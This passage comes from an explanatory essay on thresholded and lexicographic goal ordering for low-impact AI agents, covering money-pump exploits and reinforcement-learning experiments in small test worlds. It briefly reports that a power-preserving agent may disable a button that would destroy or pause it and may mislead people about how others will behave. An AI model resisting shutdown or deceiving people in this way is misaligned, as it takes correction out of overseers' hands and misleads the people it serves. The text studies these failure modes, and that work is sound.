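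where V is the probability that h would achieve g if h tried, allowing for human error, and ζ is greater than 1. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain results is worth log₂ 2, or one bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different results gives each result a probability of at most one half, so the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the choice is worth nothing. The formula for combining people favours equality. Taking away someone's last choice between two options can't be made up for by giving any amount of power to another person who already has such a choice.

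The agent never has to guess what anyone wants. In a small grid world, a locked door stood between a person and a goal that the agent didn't know. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Using human power as the secondary criterion would rule out most of the broomstick's strange plans, because people have fewer options if it tips out the water, seals the workshop or floods it. But a broomstick that took this criterion to its extreme wouldn't be modest. After filling the cauldron, it would go on to unlock doors, build bridges and teach the villagers to read. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the agent may disable a button that would destroy it and, if it thinks its help is valuable enough, even one that would pause it. It may also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help them achieve more.

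A designer could instead count only losses of human power relative to a world without the broomstick. Then the broomstick would have no reason to build bridges, and less reason to protect itself, because losing its help wouldn't count as a loss.

### Should the second goal have a limit too?

The plan with the lowest impact score can be a bad one, so the designer could stop the agent from seeking the lowest score. Suppose Mickey gives the broomstick an impact allowance of 5, so that all plans below it count as equally good, and the broomstick uses a third goal to choose among them. Three of the five plans score below 5 when impact is measured against a world without the broomstick: carrying the water and stopping (2), tipping it out afterwards (0.5) and sealing the workshop (4.5). If the third goal is to stay close to ordinary behaviour, the broomstick carries the water and stops. It no longer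 tips the water out to offset its impact, because reducing impact from 2 to 0.5 doesn't make the plan count as better.

An allowance also keeps the agent from working endlessly to reduce its impact. Without one, a broomstick that could halve its remaining impact with each extra hour of work would never finish. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of vast impact. But an allowance can't help if those probabilities keep the expected impact above the allowance.

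The agent still pursues the last goal in the list without limit, though only among the options the earlier limits allow. It makes sense to put last the goal that is least dangerous when taken to an extreme, such as staying close to ordinary behaviour, or to end with a random choice.

Extra goals don't by themselves make an agent exploitable. The capped lexicographic agent can have any number of them, as long as it compares plain averages at each stage. Mickey could keep it that way by applying the allowance to each outcome, so that an impact i below the allowance m counts as m. The agent then compares

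E[min(u, c)], then lower E[max(i, m)], then the third goal.

The earlier proof against money pumps still applies, but so does the earlier problem with exact ties. If one plan has even a slightly higher chance of exceeding the allowance, the second comparison usually determines the choice and the third goal has no effect.

Applying the allowance to expected impact makes ties common but violates independence, even if the first goal satisfies it. Suppose the allowance is 5, all options are certain to succeed, and the third goal is to save time.

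| Option | E[impact] | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A: carry by hand | 4 | 20 |
| B: use a leaky hose | 8 | 2 |
| C: already full | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flip between A and C | 2 | 10 |
| Fair coin flip between B and C | 4 | 1 |

The broomstick prefers A to B, because B exceeds the allowance, but it prefers the flip between B and C to the flip between A and C. Suppose it faces the flip between B and C, and knows that if the result is B, the neighbour will offer it A. It would accept, so it expects to spend 10 minutes on average. It will therefore do up to nine minutes of work for the neighbour before the flip in return for withdrawing the offer, provided the work adds no more than 1 unit of impact. It could have refused both this deal and the offer of A, and spent one minute on average.

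So each limit on an average can create its own money pump. The agent can prevent this by carrying a promise forward, but it needs one promise for each limit. A goal that ignores small differences between pairs of options brings back the cycles that make the coffee drinker in *Money-Pump Arguments* exploitable.

The impact measure can also cause trouble even without a limit. The proofs that the agent can't be exploited assume that each outcome has a fixed impact, but measures such as attainable utility depend on what the agent could do next. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the resulting conflicts between an agent's present and future preferences to this dependence rather than to the stepwise baseline resetting at every step. Measures that don't involve optimising over the agent's own actions are roughly consistent over time.

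Suppose the path to the well passes the sluice, and merely being able to open it counts as 5 units of impact. The neighbour offers to tie the broomstick's spare hand, so that it can't open the sluice, in return for a ditch that adds 1 unit. The broomstick accepts, although it never intended to open the sluice. This is a good trade if the broomstick cares about having less power for its own sake, but if the designer used power only as a proxy for damage, Mickey has an extra ditch and the trade has prevented no damage.

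## How have thresholded agents behaved in experiments?

Researchers have tested thresholded agents mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and learns from rewards by trial and error. The test worlds are tiny, so we can usually work out the best plan by hand and see why an agent missed it. Sometimes the agent has misjudged what its options are worth, and sometimes it has judged them correctly but the threshold itself leads it to a bad plan.

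### One table of values for each goal

For a single goal, the standard method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. This is its estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes action a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the value some way towards

reward just received + γ × (the highest Q in the next situation),

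where γ is the discount factor (at 1, later rewards count in full). This Bellman update relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of the best plan is also best.

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu trace the version for ranked goals to a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. With two goals, a typical version works like this:

1. The agent keeps a separate table for each goal.
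2. It clips the first table at a threshold τ, so that Q₁(s, a) becomes min(Q₁(s, a), τ).
3. It keeps the actions with the highest clipped value. All actions that reach τ tie, and if none does, only the best one is left.
4. Among these, it takes the action with the highest value in the second table.
5. When it updates the first table, it assumes that it will do whatever is best for the first goal from then on.

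If the first reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and γ is 1, the first table contains probabilities of success. The agent is then a probability-threshold agent that reapplies its threshold at every step.

Such an agent can make mistakes if it ignores reward it has already received. Suppose the broomstick has to deliver 90 litres and earns one point of reward for each litre it pours. It has poured 80 litres and could either fetch the last 10 in a bucket or divert the stream. Q includes only future reward, so fetching the bucket has a value of 10, which is below the threshold of 90, and only diverting the stream appears to meet it. The usual remedy is to include the reward so far in the description of the situation.

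### A ship that takes the slow route

That remedy isn't always enough. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) used a small world called Space Traders, where a ship must carry cargo to another planet and bring back the payment. The agent must have at least a 0.88 chance of completing the round trip and, within that limit, take as little time as possible.

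| Route | P(success), outward | Average time, outward | P(success), return | Average time, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

Only three of the nine possible plans meet the threshold. The best is going out directly and returning indirectly, which takes 14.5 units of time on average. Going out indirectly and returning directly takes 19.9, and going indirectly both ways takes 22.

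The Q-learning agent in this experiment predicts its own later choices correctly, and this leads it to the wrong plan. Once it reaches the far planet, it will return directly, because the direct route is faster than the indirect one and its 0.9 chance of success is above the 0.88 threshold. That uses up nearly all the risk the agent may take, so it has to go out by the indirect route, and the trip takes 19.9. The Bellman update fails because the best return trip on its own isn't part of the best round trip. Adding past reward to the state doesn't help, because the ship has not yet earned any reward for success when it reaches the far planet, whichever way it came.

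The agent's plan is dominated by another that also succeeds 90% of the time. The agent's plan always takes at least 19 units, while the other never takes more than 16.

Ding and colleagues also separated this problem from errors in the estimates. They trained the agent 20 times with a constant learning rate, so each new experience moved the estimates by the same proportion. The agent ended with the 19.9 plan in 13 runs, the slowest plan in four, a plan that misses the threshold in two and the best plan in one. When they instead reduced the learning rate gradually to zero, which let the estimates settle, all 20 runs ended with the 19.9 plan, so removing the random mistakes made the bad plan more common.

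They tried three remedies, each with the settling learning rate:

- Penalising failure as soon as it happens led to the best plan in all 20 runs. But adding one more stop to the outward journey, which delays the failure, brought back the slow plan in all 20.
- Giving the agent statistics about journeys that never reach the far planet also worked in all 20 runs. It failed in all 20 when the researchers swapped the times of the two legs, which made a different plan the best.
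- Making the agent commit to a complete plan at the start worked in 20, 19 and 20 runs out of 20 in the three versions of the world.

Commitment works because the agent no longer makes a new decision at the far planet, but it has to learn a value for every complete plan. With three actions, the number of plans grows from nine for two situations to about 3.5 billion for 20. Ding and colleagues didn't test carrying a promise forward, the fix for agents that accept a loss to avoid information. That method wouldn't require a value for every plan. An agent that went out directly would arrive with a promise of 0.88/0.9, or about 0.978, so the direct return would no longer be good enough.

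No one tries to exploit the agent in the experiments described here, but Space Traders would suit such a test. Suppose a trader offers, before departure, to close the direct route home in return for a delay of 3 units. The ship would then have to return indirectly, so it could go out directly. Its trip would take 17.5 units on average, including the delay, compared with 19.9 without the deal. An agent that learns like the one in the experiment should accept, although it could have ignored the direct route home and finished in 14.5. The trader could demand any delay below 5.4 units. This is the Independence Money Pump again, and testing it would take little more than adding one action at the start.

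### Impact first, in four small worlds

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested agents that have a task and a separate signal for impact. The signal comes from what the agent observes, so nobody has to list the side effects to avoid. It uses a potential Φ, a score for each state of the world, such as 0 when all doors are closed and −1 when any is open. At each step the impact signal is

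Φ(next state) − Φ(present state).

The agent loses 1 point for opening a door and regains it for closing the door. Over a whole run, these losses and gains add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, so the agent can work out its impact so far from the current state, without a record of the past. Krakovna's agents took away a hungry person's sushi because they compared the world with its starting state, but this comparison is less of a problem in worlds where nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

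Vamplew and colleagues compared several lexicographic rules with an ordinary Q-learning agent. One rule puts low impact first, up to a threshold, and the task second, which reverses the broomstick's order. They judged the agents by a performance score, hidden from the agents, that represents what the designer really wants.

Other researchers later tested this rule on four worlds of the same kind. In two of them, the agent delivers two bottles and may drop one if it carries both at once. Dropped bottles break in one of these worlds, but the agent can pick them up again in the other. In the third, a box blocks the way, and an agent that takes the quickest route pushes it permanently into a corner. In the fourth, the quickest route goes through doors that the agent should close behind it.

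The researchers compared the threshold rule with a plain sum of the two goals and with a smooth rule that penalises bad results on either goal more steeply the worse they are. The smooth rule replaces each value x with ln(x + 1) if x is positive and with 1 − e^(−x) otherwise, then adds the results. Each agent had 5,000 practice runs and 100 test runs, and the researchers repeated the whole process 100 times. The table gives average performance scores, where higher is better.

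| World | Threshold: practice | Threshold: test | Smooth: practice | Smooth: test | Sum: practice | Sum: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.8 | 36 | 6.5 | 36 | 1.5 | 27.4 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.1 | 43.6 | 28.0 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 43.7 |
| Box | 10.8 | 40 | −10.3 | 4.4 | −15.0 | −4 |
| Doors | 3.9 | 43 | 4.4 | 43 | −0.5 | 25 |

After training, the threshold agent matched or nearly matched the best of the other agents in all four worlds. The smooth agent did better during training in three of them but usually failed with the box.

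The threshold agent succeeded partly because its threshold was well chosen. When the researchers divided the impact signal by 10 and left the threshold alone, its test score fell from 40 to −4 with the box and from 43 to 25 with the doors. Rescaling the task reward made almost no difference. The plain-sum agent also reached 36, 43.6, 40 and 43 once the researchers multiplied the impact signal by 100, so a large enough weight on impact worked as well as a threshold here, as one would expect with so few options.

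During practice, the threshold agent sometimes stopped making progress on its task. In some trials with breakable bottles, it stalled after about 2,000 practice runs and caught up only after about 4,000. Agents take random actions while they explore, and these can break bottles. Every action that would finish the task then seems too risky, so the agent concentrates on avoiding impact instead. Vamplew and colleagues had seen the same behaviour.

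The agents stopped working because of the rule that only the first goal counts when nothing meets the threshold. The stall ended as they explored less, which could suggest a learning problem, but their risk estimates were roughly right for an agent that sometimes acted at random. In a world with a permanent risk of that size, the agent could stay paralysed for good.

### The task first, the path second

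Tercan and Prabhu studied agents with the same order of goals as the broomstick. In their mazes, an agent's first priority is to reach a goal square, and its second is to avoid bad squares. They show that thresholded Q-learning fails on a class of such problems, in which the agent is rewarded for the first goal only at the end and the second goal gives it no reason to finish.

In the simplest maze, the goal is two steps away across a bad square, or four steps away by a detour with no bad squares. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and the threshold is 1.

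- With γ below 1, only the final step has a value of 1. Everywhere else, every action falls short, so the agent takes the quickest route and crosses the bad square.
- With γ equal to 1, every action has a value of 1, because the agent could always reach the goal later. All actions tie on the first goal, so nothing makes it ever arrive.

Slack doesn't solve the problem either. If γ is 0.9, the agent needs a slack of at least 0.171 before it can take the detour. But with a slack of 0.1 or more, it may waste a step when it is next to the goal, and then another. Slack can allow the detour without allowing these wasted steps only if γ is below about 0.62, and designers normally choose a value close to 1.

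The agent delays endlessly because of how it learns. The values in its first table are calculated as if it will head for the goal from the next step on, but it never does. An agent that predicted its own behaviour correctly would see that wandering never gets it to the goal. Tercan and Prabhu tried to achieve this by having the agent learn from the actions it actually takes, but its policy then kept switching back and forth. A deadline is a simpler solution. If the broomstick must finish by 1pm and knows the time, then at the last moment when it can still finish, only filling the cauldron has any value for its first goal.

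A longer maze has four rows of bad squares, and avoiding each row takes two extra steps. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5, and the middle two carry a penalty of 4. An agent with time for two detours should avoid the first and last rows, but a single threshold can't produce this plan. The threshold applies at each step rather than to the whole journey, and the discounted value of reaching the goal rises as the agent gets closer. A threshold low enough to allow the first detour therefore allows all the others too.

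Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the whole policy instead of learning a value for each action:

1. For each goal, the algorithm estimates which small change in the policy would improve that goal fastest.
2. It picks the most important goal that is still below its threshold, or the last goal if all the others have reached theirs.
3. If the best change for that goal would harm a more important one, it bends the change until it no longer does. An adjustable angle controls how cautious it is.
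4. If no such change exists, it stops.

Tercan and Prabhu ran this projection algorithm from ten random starting points in each of two mazes, and counted a run as successful if the final policy worked in at least 90% of 100 attempts. Seven of the ten runs succeeded when avoiding bad squares came first and speed second, but only four did when reaching the goal square came first and avoiding bad squares second. These results are better than those of thresholded Q-learning, which fails completely on both problems, but still poor for mazes that a person could solve at a glance. Tercan and Prabhu expect that combining their method with a more stable learning algorithm would help.

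In a third test, the agent had to find one fruit among the 32 at the ends of a branching tree, given priorities for six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning failed there too, although it had worked on similar problems with fewer goals. The projection algorithm succeeded, but only when its angle was set correctly.

In all these tests, the designer specifies in advance what counts as a side effect. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) also put the task first, but their agent learns a penalty for side effects after deployment, from human feedback or its own exploration.

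### Strict priority is easier to learn

Learning theory offers stronger guarantees for agents without a threshold. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning for strictly ranked goals eventually finds the best policy. The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent either discounts future rewards or is certain to finish. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation.

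Learned values almost never tie exactly, so the algorithm treats them as tied if they differ by less than a small tolerance. The proof's remaining condition is that this tolerance is smaller than the smallest real difference between two actions, which the designer usually can't know in advance. With a larger tolerance ε, the agent may lose up to ε/(1 − γ) on its first goal in the long run, because it can give up a little at every step. For example, a tolerance of 0.001 with γ = 0.99 allows a loss of 0.1.

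The theorem also covers the capped lexicographic agent, if its first reward is the capped value of the final outcome, but it doesn't cover an agent with a required probability of success. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* made the same distinction for planning. So the capped lexicographic agent is the easiest to train, but it will cause almost any impact for a tiny gain in its task.

Recent work has continued to move away from thresholds, mainly because they are awkward to set. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises Tercan and Prabhu's projection algorithm and one of Skalse's methods because the designer has to tune thresholds to the scale of the rewards. LPPG-RL instead uses a series of projections and balances the goals automatically. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents that put obeying norms before reward. It includes a thresholded version but calls it more controversial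 than strict priority, since the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

The same problem of ranked goals arises in training language models. *SPA* (2025) trains them to put harmlessness first and helpfulness second. Making a model as harmless as possible before starting on helpfulness isn't feasible, so the method only approximates the strict order. It builds pairs of preferred and rejected answers that reflect this order, then fine-tunes the model on them.

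These last two projects put safety first. Strict priority suits that order much better than it suits the broomstick's, which puts the task first, so the case for dropping thresholds doesn't carry over to agents like the broomstick.
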